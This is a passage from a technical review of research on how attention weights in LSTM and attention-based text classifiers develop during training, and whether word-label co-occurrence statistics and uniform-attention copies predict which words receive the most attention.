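Sun and Lu produced something close to this case on real data. Their model computes the attention logit as a = h · V / λ, where V is a trained vector and λ is a constant chosen in advance. A large λ shrinks all the logits, so the weights stay nearly uniform. In models that used plain word embeddings as hidden states, raising λ from 10 to 10,000 changed accuracy from 82.2% to 79.6% on SST and from 89.2% to 89.3% on IMDb. Accuracy on 20 Newsgroups stayed at 92.8%. With λ = 100 on SST, the logits lay roughly between −0.05 and 0.10, so the highest weight in a sentence could exceed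 the lowest by only about 16%.

The ranking in that SST model did have a pattern, with words typical of positive reviews having lower attention logits than neutral words and words typical of negative reviews. This pattern is a poor guide to importance, since positive words are as useful for the task as negative ones. Sun and Lu attribute it to a side effect of training. Training raises a positive word's token logit by moving its embedding in the direction of the output vector W. If W and V are not perpendicular, this movement also changes the word's attention logit, even when the gradient derived above is zero. The side effect shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, while the changes that training makes through the attention weights shrink in proportion to 1/λ², so the side effect dominates when λ is large.

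The first premise is therefore not quite true, because attention logits can also change as a by-product of changes elsewhere in the network. In Sun and Lu's model, the sign of V · W determines whether positive words end up with higher or lower logits than negative ones. If positive and negative texts mirror each other, as their analysis assumes, the data favour neither sign, so the starting values would have to determine it. They report similar patterns from different initialisations, so it is unclear how often the order reverses.

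### Small effects at the end of training

The second premise is that if attention has little effect in a finished classifier, the loss hardly depended on the attention weights at any point in training. Measurements on a finished model can't establish that.

Another invented text shows how the gradient can grow and then shrink. The text has a positive label and contains one informative word and three neutral words with token logits of 0. All four attention weights stay at 0.25. As the classifier learns, the informative word's token logit grows. The last column gives the negative of the gradient, which is the rate at which training would raise that word's attention logit.

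| Token logit of the informative word | p | Upward push on its attention logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 24 | 0.998 | 0.01 |

At first, training does not push attention towards the word, because the classifier has not yet learned that the word matters. The push grows with the token logit, then fades once the prediction is confident. Every run that learned the word would have passed through the middle rows, where the push is towards the same word each time. Someone who measured only the last row would miss this and might conclude that the weights had always been free to drift, because by then the loss hardly depends on attention.

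The table also shows why a comparison with uniform weights is a poor guide to the gradient. The weights are uniform in every row, so attention's contribution by that measure is always exactly zero, yet the push rises to 0.21. Erasing a word is a better guide, because the effect on z depends on α_l and z − γ_l, two of the three factors in the gradient. If z would stay the same whichever single word was erased, the text's attention logits have no gradient, but this too holds only at the moment of measurement.

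Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, found a similar decline in trained networks. Their task was to label mosaics of five pictures, one of which showed a car, a plane or a bird and determined the label. The other four came from unrelated categories. They fixed the attention weight on the relevant picture at various levels, trained the rest of the classifier, and measured how much a slightly higher weight would have reduced the loss. With the kind of attention used in the standard text classifier, the loss eventually approached zero at moderately high weights well short of 1, so by then a higher weight could reduce it very little.

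When the attention and the classifier were trained together, attention improved quickly at first and then stalled. The finished model labelled 75.3% of test mosaics correctly, but only 37.1% of all test mosaics had both a confident correct label and a weight above 0.8 on the relevant picture. Many of the other correct labels came with a middling weight. The pictures determined the direction in which such a weight moved, but its size depends on when the classifier became confident, which could plausibly vary with the seed.

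When weights stall in this way, their exact values may be hard to predict, but it may be easy to predict which position has the largest weight. Almost the reverse is true of weights that never had a gradient.

### Token logits during training

Snell and colleagues describe a case which suggests that weights can be arbitrary even where attention matters a great deal, so low contribution may not be the problem in itself. They trained translation-style networks to copy their input, which always consisted of the same 40 words in a new order. Copying depends heavily on attention, because the network has to find the right input word at each step. But every input and every output contained the same words, so counts of which words occur together gave no information about which input word went with which output word. The network learned the task with some of 20 random seeds and failed with others.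 When each input contained 40 words drawn from a set of 60, the counts became informative and the network succeeded with every seed.

In this experiment, the seed determined whether learning succeeded at all, which is not quite the same as determining which words received attention. Still, chance had a large effect on a task that needs attention, because the network had no early knowledge of individual words to guide it.

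In another experiment, Snell and colleagues removed that knowledge from text classifiers by freezing a randomly initialised network and training only its attention layer. The token logits still varied, but at random, so attention could only follow differences produced by the starting values. The researchers checked how often the most attended position in a normally trained model was among the top 5% of positions in the frozen one. At the training step where the match was best, the rate ranged from 8% on Yelp to 19% on 20 Newsgroups, compared with 5% to 8% by chance. An attention layer trained on uninformative token logits ends up with weights that bear little relation to those of a normally trained model.

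The starting point can matter even when the token logits are informative and distinct. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the attention layer can settle on a locally optimal token, which scores higher than its closest competitors but lower than another token in the text. The proof covers training runs that start with attention strongly favouring that token, whereas an ordinary classifier starts with near-uniform attention. In the simplest case they study, a single text where all tokens except the best have equal scores, training finds the best token from any starting point.

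Weights that have little effect will be ranked arbitrarily only if the token logits within a text are flat or redundant while the attention layer is still learning. If the logits are flat from the beginning, the layer never receives a consistent gradient. If they become flat later, because the encoder gradually spreads the evidence over all positions, attention will already have shifted towards the words that stood out first. The finished classifier can look the same in both cases, with accuracy that barely changes when the weights are made uniform. For film reviews, the ranking would be arbitrary only if the encoder spread a reviewer's verdict almost evenly over the text before the attention layer learned to favour words like "brilliant" and "waste".

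## Why weights that have little effect might still be predictable

Training can keep shifting attention weights in one direction without changing any predicted label, because the loss continues to fall as correct predictions become more confident. If the association between words and labels in the training texts determines that direction, it will be the same in every run, and the weights will be predictable even if they have little effect on decisions.

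### One keyword among neutral words

An invented review, "a rather brilliant film", has a positive label and token logits of (0, 0, 4, 0). Uniform weights give a weighted sum z of 1 and a probability p of 0.73 that the review is positive. Weights of (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1) raise z to 2.8 and p to 0.94. The prediction is positive in both cases, as it would be under any other weights. Attending more to "brilliant" therefore does not improve accuracy on this review, but it cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.06.

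At uniform weights, the gradient of the loss with respect to each attention logit is (p − y) · α · (γ − z). This is about −0.20 for "brilliant" and +0.07 for each of the others, so training moves attention towards "brilliant".

A different seed would give the keyword a somewhat different token logit, but this hardly affects the push, which is 0.18 for a token logit of 3 and 0.21 for a token logit of 5. In a negative review, a word like "dreadful", with a token logit of −4, gets the same upward push of 0.20 as "brilliant", because p − y and γ − z both change sign.

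Few real words occur with only one label. Suppose 95% of the training reviews with these token logits are positive. The average gradient on the keyword is then −0.16, and attention still moves towards it. If only 60% are positive, the average gradient is +0.10 and attention moves away from it, because a token logit of 4 now overstates the evidence. Training would also lower the token logit itself. These percentages come from the training texts, so they don't vary with the seed.

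The seed determines the first pushes, because token logits start out as small random numbers. But small token logits make small pushes. A word whose token logit is 0.06 above the average of a four-word text gets a push of less than 0.01. For the weights to be predictable, the token logits have to become informative before these random pushes move attention very far.

### Sun and Lu's polarity and attention scores

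For their model with the scaling factor λ, Sun and Lu worked out how the pushes add up over a whole training set. They assume that each hidden state is the word's embedding e, so a word has the same polarity score (its token logit, γ_e = e · W) and the same attention score (its attention logit, a_e = e · V / λ) wherever it occurs.

They divide words into three groups. Positive words appear often and only in positive texts, negative words appear often and only in negative texts, and neutral words appear evenly in both. They call the positive and negative words "polarity tokens". They also assume that the dataset is balanced and symmetric, so that swapping all the labels would give the same dataset with positive and negative words exchanged.

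Two sums over all the occurrences of a word in the training texts describe what training does to it:

π(e) = Σ (y − p) α

ρ(e) = Σ (y − p) α (γ_e − z)

The factor y − p is positive in positive texts and negative in negative ones, so π(e) is positive for positive words, negative for negative words, and near zero for neutral words. At the start, when p is about 0.5 and the weights are uniform, π(e) for texts of equal length L is roughly the number of times the word occurs in positive texts minus the number of times it occurs in negative texts, divided by 2L.

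The second sum, ρ(e), is the total upward push on the word's attention logit. It is above zero for both positive and negative words once their token logits stand out. Sun and Lu treat it as close to zero for neutral words, but it is more likely to be below zero, because the pushes within any one text add up to zero and those on neutral words have to offset the rest. This would widen the gap between neutral words and the positive and negative ones, which supports Sun and Lu's conclusion.

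With N training texts and small steps, the two scores change at these rates:

dγ_e/dt = (1/N) [ |W|² π(e) + (V · W / λ) ρ(e) + Σ_j (y − p) α_j (e · e_j) ]

da_e/dt = (1/N) [ (|V|² / λ²) ρ(e) + (V · W / λ) π(e) + (1/λ²) Σ_j (y − p) α_j (γ_j − z) (e · e_j) ]

The sums over j run over every position in every training text. In the first equation, the π(e) term pushes the token logits of positive and negative words apart. The last term reinforces this separation once words of the same polarity have similar embeddings. Sun and Lu show that such similarity is desirable near a minimum of the loss.

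In the second equation, the ρ(e) term raises the attention logits of all polarity tokens. The π(e) term, the side effect described earlier, moves positive and negative words in opposite directions. Through the last term, words push each other up if their embeddings are similar and down if they are opposed. Sun and Lu expect this last term to start near zero, and it may later become positive for polarity tokens.

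The side effect dominates when λ is very large. When λ is very small, the V · W term in the first equation is no longer negligible and can distort the token logits themselves. Attention is easiest to interpret when λ is between these extremes or V · W is close to zero. In those cases, the words that most strongly indicate either label get high attention logits.

### Tests on real text

Sun and Lu trained such models on SST, IMDb and two selections from 20 Newsgroups, one with two topics and one with three (motorcycles, medicine and guns). The embeddings had 100 dimensions and started from random values, so earlier training on other text could not have influenced the result. After training, they selected words by their counts. In the two-label datasets, a positive word had to occur more than five times in positive texts and more than three times as often in positive texts as in negative ones.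 Negative words had to meet the same condition with the labels swapped, and neutral words had to occur almost equally often with both labels.

At λ = 10, positive and negative words generally had higher attention logits than neutral words on the three two-label datasets. On the three-topic task, words typical of one topic tended to have higher logits than neutral words. Additive attention, which the standard classifier uses, showed a similar pattern on SST.

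These models provide a direct test of the claim that attention weights are unpredictable when attention contributes little. Setting λ to 10,000, which makes the weights practically uniform, did not lower accuracy on IMDb or the two-topic version of 20 Newsgroups, and accuracy on the three-topic version rose from 93.4% to 94.5%. Attention at λ = 10 therefore contributed nothing measurable to accuracy on these tasks, yet one could have predicted from word counts which words would tend to have high attention logits. On SST, attention may have helped a little.

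In another test, Sun and Lu kept λ large but added a penalty that kept V · W small. Positive and negative tokens then generally had higher attention logits than neutral words, although test accuracy did not improve significantly. The attention weights were nearly uniform and so had almost no influence on the output, but their ranking still followed the labels.

Sun and Lu give no measure of agreement between runs. They also examined only words at the extremes, so the results don't show how well counts would predict the order of two moderately positive words.

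Attention weights are also harder to predict than logits, because a word's weight depends on the rest of the text. In the SST test sentence "is this progress", all three words had negative attention logits, but "progress" had the highest and so got the largest weight. A heat map would strongly highlight "progress", even though its negative logit marks it as unimportant.

Lu, Mao and Nayak (2020) reached a similar conclusion by proof in *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models*. For a simple text classification task, they found an identity that links a discriminative word's embedding to its attention logit throughout training. They used it to prove that a simple attention classifier must converge to attending to such words as it trains.

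### The output layer learns before attention does

More recent theory addresses the worry about random early pushes. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* proves that the first step of gradient descent adds a component along the output vector to each word's embedding, in proportion to the word's importance in the training data. The token logits therefore reflect the dataset after a single step, when attention is still close to uniform.

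Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, followed the attention layer one step further. In their model, every text is a set of L random noise vectors. Positive texts also have a fixed signal vector added to R of these vectors, at positions that vary from text to text. The attention vector (their "query"), the output vector and a bias all start at zero. Their theorem holds in the limit where the number of entries per vector and the number of texts grow large in proportion to each other.

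After one gradient step, the output vector points partly along the signal, but the attention vector is still zero, because its gradient depends on the output vector. The second step aligns the attention vector with the signal too. With enough training texts, the two become almost parallel or almost opposite, so training sets from the same source produce nearly the same line.

The first step gets weaker as texts get longer, because a plain average dilutes the signal. In one of Barnfield and colleagues' example settings, with as many texts as vector entries, their formula gives a cosine between output vector and signal of 0.75 for texts of 10 positions and 0.34 for texts of 100 positions, with everything else the same. Attention therefore has less guidance in long documents when it begins to change.

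The attention vector can also end up pointing away from the signal, so that informative positions get less weight than noise. Whether this happens depends on the learning rates, the loss, the share of positive texts and the strength of the signal. Someone who knew these could work out the direction in advance, so attention can be predictable even when it highlights the wrong positions.

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) tested whether the order of learning matters in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*. Their network has to decide whether a string of any length contains one particular symbol, but it isn't given that symbol's identity. It has one attention logit and one output weight per symbol.

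They prove two theorems about this task, which differ in the order of training:

- Suppose attention starts uniform and takes a single gradient step before the output layer has learned anything. With nine or more symbols in the alphabet, there is then always some target symbol for which no later training of the output layer can bring the loss close to zero.
- Suppose instead that everything starts at zero, the output layer takes one step, attention takes one sufficiently large step, and the output layer then trains further. The loss can then get as low as desired, whichever symbol is the target.

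In experiments with 50 symbols, averaged over 50 seeds, training attention first reached 76% accuracy, while training the output layer first reached 100%. When ordinary gradient descent trained both layers together, the output weights separated first. Attention had barely begun to favour the target after 31 steps and favoured it almost completely after 127. Attention also lagged at the start of training on five other tasks, although only briefly on one. A task that needed four attention heads (parallel attention layers) was an exception to the rule that the output layer has to be trained first. Training attention alone reached 94% on that task, possibly because some of the random output weights happened to favour a target symbol from the start.

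Attention matters a great deal in the symbol task, since training only the output layer reached 86%. The theorems therefore show why attention follows the output layer, but they don't cover classifiers that don't need attention.

Two other works describe the same delay. *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (2024) proves that attention scores move little in the first phase of training. *Context Staircase* (2026) reports that in a small attention model, embeddings first follow label statistics while attention is nearly uniform, and attention to noise tokens then decays to almost zero.

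Vashisht and Ramaswamy prove a theorem about inputs with one relevant segment, whose vector depends only on the class. The class vectors are perpendicular to one another and to all irrelevant segments, and the irrelevant segments average out to zero. If the attention vector and output layer start at zero and follow the average gradient in very small steps, the attention vector always points along the sum of the class vectors, and only its length changes. Before training begins, one can therefore predict which segment will get the most weight, although the size of that weight depends on how long training lasts.

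### Concentration on a single position

In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) prove a result that is less favourable to predictability. Their model has a fixed number of positions, each with an attention logit and a vector that training can change freely. The target is a single fixed direction, so every position could learn to supply it equally well. All attention logits start at zero, but the initial token logits differ slightly between positions.

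With the logistic loss and infinitely small steps, the order of the positions never changes and the gaps between their token logits keep growing, just as a small initial lead grows between two redundant words in a text classifier. The attention weights converge to 1 on one position and 0 on all others.

Attention concentrates on the position with the highest token logit at the start of training. In a randomly initialised network, that position depends on the seed. The theorem therefore lets us predict that the weights will concentrate on one position, but not which one. With a squared loss, the gradient fades sooner and the weights concentrate only partially.

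Unlike in the keyword example, nothing in the data distinguishes the positions. In a text classifier, "brilliant" and "film" have their own embeddings, which training updates in every text where they occur. The token logit of "brilliant" grows because of the labels on those texts, and any small initial lead for "film" soon disappears. Theory also gives a different winner when one token is better than the rest. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) proves that, for binary classification with an exponential loss, if training converges, it separates the optimal token from all others in each input.

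Truong (2026), in *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models*, proves that when inputs mix a hidden signal with noise, the attention vector converges to the direction of the signal or its opposite. This result applies only indirectly to classifiers, because the model has no labels or output layer and training maximises the average squared length of the weighted sum.

Varre and colleagues also tested a task where attention is unnecessary. They divided a vocabulary into separate sets, one for each label, and drew every word of a text from the same set. Any single word then reveals the label, so any attention weights will work. They still expected a small transformer to concentrate its attention on a few words, and tested this by trying to flip the prediction by changing one word. Flipping it was easy with one layer and one head, and became harder as they added heads and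 layers. Attention can therefore become concentrated even when this doesn't improve accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained from another seed would favour the same words, and their theorem gives some reason to doubt it when all words are equally informative.

### Equal keywords, early stopping and recurrent encoders

Film reviews often contain several different words that are equally informative, a case most of these theorems don't cover. Barnfield and colleagues allow several informative positions, but all of them carry the same signal vector. If a review contains both "brilliant" and "superb", the theory predicts that both will get more weight than "film", but it predicts which of the two will get more only if their counts in the training texts differ enough.

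The theorems also describe either one or two idealised training steps or endless training, whereas researchers usually stop when accuracy on held-out texts is best. If they stop before the attention weights have changed much, the ranking of the weights may still reflect the random starting values. If they stop later, the timing mainly affects the size of the weights. In the keyword example, suppose the token logits stay fixed and the attention logits follow their gradients in small steps. Raising the weight of "brilliant" from 0.7 to 0.9 then takes about four times as long as raising it from 0.25 to 0.7. Two runs that stop at different times can therefore give the same word the highest weight, even though the size of that weight differs considerably.

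The most serious gap is that the proofs do not cover recurrent encoders, which the standard classifiers use. The proofs treat each position's vector as separate from its neighbours, and Sun and Lu's analysis gives each word the same embedding in every text. An LSTM spreads the evidence from a word such as "brilliant" over other hidden states.

The table gives Sun and Lu's test accuracy in percent, with and without an LSTM, to give a rough idea of how much this matters. At λ = 0.001, the softmax magnifies tiny differences between positions, so almost all the weight probably falls on one position from the start.

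| Dataset | Embeddings only, λ = 0.001 | Embeddings only, λ = 10 | LSTM, λ = 0.001 | LSTM, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 55.3 | 82.2 | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| IMDb | 55.5 | 89.2 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups, two topics | 54.8 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 91.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups, three topics | 31.8 | 93.4 | 90.1 | 93.4 |

Without an encoder, extreme attention reduces accuracy almost to chance. With an LSTM, it reduces accuracy by 0.1 to 3.3 points. Part of this difference may come from the regularisation that Sun and Lu applied only to the models with an extra layer. But a model with the same regularisation and a simple linear layer in place of the LSTM reached only 67.9% on SST and 73.3% on IMDb, so most of the difference probably comes from the LSTM.

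The LSTM can apparently carry enough evidence for the classifier to almost any position. There is then less reason for an attention layer on top of it to favour the hidden state at "brilliant" over its neighbours, and the position that stands out first may depend on how the encoder spreads the evidence. The word counts that predict attention in Sun and Lu's simpler models could therefore be a weaker guide in recurrent classifiers. For this reason, Snell and colleagues used a lexical probe to measure what information each hidden state contains about the label.

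## Predicting a model's attention from a copy trained without it

If attention follows associations between words and labels that the rest of the network learns anyway, it should be predictable from a copy of the classifier that never learns attention. Snell and colleagues tested this on six datasets. They trained one classifier normally and a copy with uniform attention, and checked how well they could use the copy to predict which position gets the most attention in the normal classifier.

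### Word knowledge before attention

Snell and colleagues treat classification as translating a text into a single word, its label. The network's association of "brilliant" with the positive label is then an example of what they call "knowledge to translate individual words". In their two-stage account of training, the network learns such associations while attention is still close to uniform, and attention follows them afterwards.

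A training set of two texts shows where the delay comes from. "Film film" is negative and "film brilliant" is positive, and α is the share of attention on "brilliant" in the positive text. To keep the algebra short, let the loss be the score of the negative text minus the score of the positive one:

loss = γ_film − [(1 − α) γ_film + α γ_brilliant] = α (γ_film − γ_brilliant)

If each quantity follows its own gradient, γ_brilliant rises at the rate α, γ_film falls at the same rate, and α rises at the rate γ_brilliant − γ_film. When the token logits start equal and α starts at 0.5, attention does not move at first. After a short time t, the gap between the token logits is about t, while α has grown by about t²/2. At t = 0.1, the gap is 0.1 and α is 0.505.

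Training moves attention to "brilliant" even though the classifier can reach a low loss without this shift. With α fixed at 0.5, token logits of −K for "film" and 3K for "brilliant" give the two texts scores of −K and K, so increasing K makes the loss arbitrarily low.

*Understanding Attention Training via Output Relevance* (2020), an anonymous conference submission that is evidently an earlier draft of Snell and colleagues' paper, measures this order in recurrent networks. It uses two tasks, detecting a keyword in a sequence of 40 symbols and German–English translation. On both tasks, averaged over 50 runs, the positions with the strongest evidence for the correct output came to match the final attention of a model trained with a different seed earlier in training than the attention weights did.

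The two stages overlap in practice. In the word co-occurrence task of *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis*, attention and the other layers change together after the first phase. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes an attention layer and a linear layer that reinforce each other from the first phase onwards. The label in that task depends on whether the first and last symbols match, so no single symbol favours either label. This makes the task a poor model of film reviews. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) reports that attention can repeatedly concentrate and spread out again, on both synthetic and realistic data. If text classifiers behaved this way, the accuracy of a prediction of their attention would depend on when training stopped.

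### The lexical probe

The lexical probe β_l is the probability that the classifier would give to the correct label if it attended to position l alone:

β_l = σ((2y − 1) γ_l)

The label y is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, so the factor 2y − 1 only sets the sign. For the invented text "a truly moving film", with token logits of 0.2, 1.0, 3.0 and 0.6, the probe values are 0.55, 0.73, 0.95 and 0.65. With a negative label, they would be 0.45, 0.27, 0.05 and 0.35, and "a" would have the highest value.

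The probe therefore uses the correct label, which the attention layer never receives. In a positive review containing "a dreadful start but a brilliant end", the word "dreadful" may well get the most attention, because training on negative reviews has raised its attention logit, although its probe value is the lowest in the text. Ranking words by the absolute value of their token logit would have predicted this. The attention layer can compute that value exactly, because |γ_l| = ReLU(W · h_l) + ReLU(−W · h_l), and Snell and colleagues' attention layer is a weighted sum of such terms. Agreement with the probe can thus understate how predictable attention is in texts with both strongly positive and strongly negative words.

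### The co-occurrence table and the proxy model

To explain where knowledge of individual words comes from, Snell and colleagues count how often each word occurs with each label. Each occurrence of a word in a text of L words adds 1/L to the table entry for that word and the text's label. The table below covers four invented texts: two positive ("a brilliant film" and "brilliant and moving") and two negative ("a dreadful film" and "dreadful and dull").

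| Word | With positive label | With negative label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| moving | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| a, and, film (each) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| dull | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| dreadful | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

Snell and colleagues derive how training begins for a simplified network whose embeddings start at random and have a very large number of entries. With two labels, a word's score for the positive label initially grows at the rate in the last column. Sun and Lu's analysis starts from much the same difference in counts.

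Both "brilliant" and "moving" occur only in positive texts, but the score of "brilliant" grows twice as fast because it occurs twice as often. IBM Model 1, an algorithm from 1993 that learns which words in two languages are translations of each other, begins with the same table but divides each entry by the word's total. This gives "brilliant" and "moving" a probability of 1 for the positive label and "film" a probability of 0.5. In "a brilliant film", the algorithm would then attribute the label to "brilliant" with probability 1 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5, which is analogous to an attention weight.

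The proxy model turns this into something that researchers can train. It has no encoder and no learned attention. It averages the embeddings of the words and passes the average to one linear layer:

p = σ((1/L) Σ W · e_l)

Here e_l is the embedding of the word at position l. Word order doesn't affect the result, hence the name "bag of words". With two labels, the proxy is equivalent to logistic regression on word frequencies. When Snell and colleagues fitted an ordinary logistic regression as a check, it matched the uniform copy's probe about as well as the proxy did.

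### The test and its results

The test runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier normally and find the position with the most attention in each validation text.
2. Train a copy of the same architecture, LSTM included, with every attention weight fixed at 1/L.
3. Compute the copy's lexical probe at every position of the same texts.
4. Count a hit if fewer than 5% of the positions have a higher probe value than the position found in step 1.

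Agreement is the percentage of texts with a hit. Chance agreement is not exactly 5% because the number of positions must be a whole number. The table also gives attention's agreement with the normal classifier's own probe. The last column is for a control with a frozen network, described below.

| Dataset | Chance | Uniform copy's probe | Own probe | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 5 | 65 | 63 | 19 |
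| IMDb | 5 | 53 | 60 | 9 |
| Amazon | 6 | 52 | 62 | 15 |
| AG News | 6 | 39 | 48 | 17 |
| SST | 8 | 20 | 25 | 14 |
| Yelp | 6 | 18 | 35 | 8 |

Agreement is between 2 and 13 times chance in every case. Sampling error can't explain even the weak results, since it is only about one percentage point on SST's 1,421 validation sentences.

The 20 Newsgroups result is evidence against the claim that weights are unpredictable when attention contributes little. Learned attention added only 0.008 to the F1 score on that task in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments, yet the most attended position is among the copy's top 5% in two texts out of three. On AG News, where attention added 0.004, agreement is still six times chance. The results also don't support the weaker claim that predictability falls as contribution falls. Among the four datasets that both groups used, attention helped most on IMDb, then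 SST, 20 Newsgroups and AG News, but ranking them by agreement gives a different order. Four datasets are very few for such a comparison, though, and the two groups trained their models separately.

A rougher comparison is with translation, which does need attention. On five translation datasets, agreement with a uniform copy is between 29% and 36%, lower than on four of the six classification datasets. Part of the difference may arise because the translation models have a nonlinear output layer and a probe that also depends on the words produced so far.

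The normal classifier's probe sets a rough limit on this method's accuracy, because it is applied to the network that computed the attention weights. It finds the most attended position in at most 63% of texts. On every dataset except Yelp, the uniform copy's probe does at least three quarters as well as the normal classifier's, and on 20 Newsgroups it does slightly better. Most of what a probe can reveal about attention can therefore be found in a network that never learned attention weights.

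On Yelp, the copy does learn which words matter. Snell and colleagues also used gradients to estimate each word's influence on the output. The most influential word was among the copy's top 5% in 59% of Yelp reviews, but the most attended position was in that top 5% in only 18%. Attention in that classifier seems to follow something other than evidence from single words. Punctuation is one candidate, since it received far more than its share of attention in Mohankumar and colleagues' ordinary Yelp model.

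Snell and colleagues applied the same top-5% test to the word-count proxy, measuring how often the copy's highest probe position was among the proxy's highest. This happened in 82% of texts on IMDb, 77% on Amazon, 75% on Yelp, 55% on AG News, 41% on 20 Newsgroups and 34% on SST. On Yelp, word counts reproduce the copy well but not the normally trained model's attention. On 20 Newsgroups, the copy predicts attention well, but word counts reproduce the copy only moderately. Snell and colleagues do not report how well the proxy itself predicts attention, and multiplying the percentages from the two tests would not give the answer.

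### Reading agreement as accuracy

An agreement of 53% is hard to judge on its own, because even two normal runs don't attend identically. Snell and colleagues therefore trained another normal classifier from a different seed and found the first checkpoint at which its attention matched the original's better than the uniform copy's probe did. The accuracy at that checkpoint indicates how far a normal run has to train before it predicts the original's attention better than the copy does.

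They repeated the comparison with Kendall's τ, which measures agreement across the whole ranking. If τ is 0.2, two positions picked at random are in the same order in both rankings 60% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

| Dataset | Accuracy when overtaken, top 5% | τ with the copy's probe | Accuracy when overtaken, τ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 91 | 0.16 | 61 | 94 |
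| IMDb | 87 | 0.13 | 71 | 90 |
| Amazon | 82 | 0.15 | 70 | 90 |
| AG News | 94 | 0.26 | 89 | 96 |
| SST | 78 | 0.12 | 77 | 84 |
| Yelp | 90 | 0.20 | 87 | 96 |

By the top-5% measure, a classifier must be almost fully trained before its current attention predicts its final attention better than the copy does. On 20 Newsgroups, for example, it must reach 91% accuracy, and its final accuracy is 94%.

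This makes the copy look better than it is, because the method uses accuracy to measure how far attention has been learned. When a classifier hardly needs attention, its accuracy can approach the final value while the attention weights have barely left their starting values. On Yelp, an agreement only 12 points above chance corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. In Multi30k translation, which does need attention, an agreement of 31% corresponds to getting 43% of the output words right, compared with a final 66%. The measure is also coarse, because Snell and colleagues evaluated their classifiers only every 250 steps after the first 250. On IMDb, agreements of 53%, 60% and 62% all correspond to the same accuracy.

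The results in the τ columns are weaker. On 20 Newsgroups, a normal run overtakes the copy when it is right 61% of the time, not far above guessing. The copy is good at finding the top position there, but a τ of 0.16 means it gets the order of two random positions right only 58% of the time. The datasets also rank differently by τ, with AG News and Yelp now in front. The one or two brightest words of a heat map are much easier to predict than the rest of it.

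### Removing the word knowledge

As a control, Snell and colleagues froze the rest of the network and trained only the attention layer, so the token logits stayed random. On all six datasets, the frozen network predicted the most attended position less well than the uniform copy did. Both had the same architecture and training texts, so the predictability must come mainly from what the encoder and output layer learn about words, whether or not attention is useful to the finished classifier.

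On SST the contrast is slight, with 14% for the frozen network and 20% for the uniform copy. The frozen network also does better than chance on every dataset, and nearly four times as well as chance on 20 Newsgroups. This may be partly because a keyword's random token logit has the right sign about half the time, and when it does, the attention layer gains by attending to that keyword. Freezing is also an imprecise intervention, because it removes everything the encoder would have learned, including how to combine neighbouring words.

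Copying tasks isolate the word knowledge better. In the task with 40 reordered words, every pair of words has the same value in the co-occurrence table, and training failed with some random seeds. Snell and colleagues added a version in which each input was a reordering of either the numbers 1 to 40 or the numbers 41 to 80. A model can then learn from word counts which set the output comes from, but not which input word goes with which output word. Some runs of this version also failed to learn.

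Whether a network learned to copy depended on the starting values of its attention layer. Snell and colleagues classed starting values as good if a network with one attention layer learned to copy with them, and bad if it did not. A network with eight parallel attention layers usually failed if all eight had bad starting values, but usually learned if just one had good values.

### Short texts and long texts

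The top-5% rule is stricter for short texts. In a 16-word sentence, 5% of the length is 0.8 positions, so a hit requires the most attended position to have the highest probe value. The same is true of any text up to 20 words long. In a 178-word review, the median length for the IMDb validation texts, the most attended position's probe value only has to be among the nine highest, and in a 207-word newsgroup post, among the eleven highest.

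The share of positions is about the same in each case, but neighbouring hidden states are not independent. If an LSTM passes evidence from "brilliant" on to the next word, attention in one network may peak on "brilliant" while the probe in the other peaks on the next word. The top positions in a long text can include both words, but those in an SST sentence can include only one. Except on Yelp, agreement rises steadily with text length, from 20% on SST to 65% on 20 Newsgroups. Some of that increase could come from the rule itself. It could equally reflect the data, because the SST training set is small and a single sentence has few clear keywords. Yelp and Amazon reviews have nearly the same median length but very different agreement, so length is at most part of the explanation.

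### Evidence that drifts away from the keyword

As the uniform copy trains, its agreement with normal attention first rises and then falls. Snell and colleagues report the maximum across 22 checkpoints. With hundreds or thousands of validation texts, luck in picking the best checkpoint adds a few points at most. They consider this comparable to reporting results on a development set. But someone with only the copy would not know when to stop training it, because finding the best step requires the attention weights that the copy is supposed to predict.

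A synthetic task helps to explain the decline. Each text consists of 40 numbers between 1 and 40, and it is positive only if it contains the number 1. Snell and colleagues trained a classifier with uniform attention and tracked the token logits of the positive texts. Early in training, the token logit was highest at the 1 and second highest at the next position, while the last position and the text's average were lower. After long training, it was by far the highest at the last position and second highest at the position after the 1. The logit at the 1 itself had fallen to about the average.

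Under uniform attention every position has the same weight, so the loss does not depend on where in the text the evidence sits. The LSTM can carry the information that a 1 has occurred to the end of the sequence, and training does not force it to keep that information at the keyword. When it does carry it forward, the probe at a position no longer measures the network's information about the word there. This complicates the comparison of contribution with predictability, because researchers measure contribution with a fully trained uniform model, but the probe that best predicts attention comes from an earlier stage of training, before the model has spread the evidence across positions.

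Almost all the paper's reviewers objected to the assumption that information about a word stays at its position. The published version answers them in a section titled "Reasons to Reject". It concedes that information spreads, but compares the assumption to friction, which remains a useful concept for engineers although physics reduces it to electromagnetic forces between particles. It argues that a theory should be judged by its predictions, and notes that this one correctly predicted the failures in the copying task, which one of its authors had not expected. This is a fair defence of the general account, but it helps less with Yelp and SST, where the theory's predictions of attention are weak.

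### Attention that does not follow the probe

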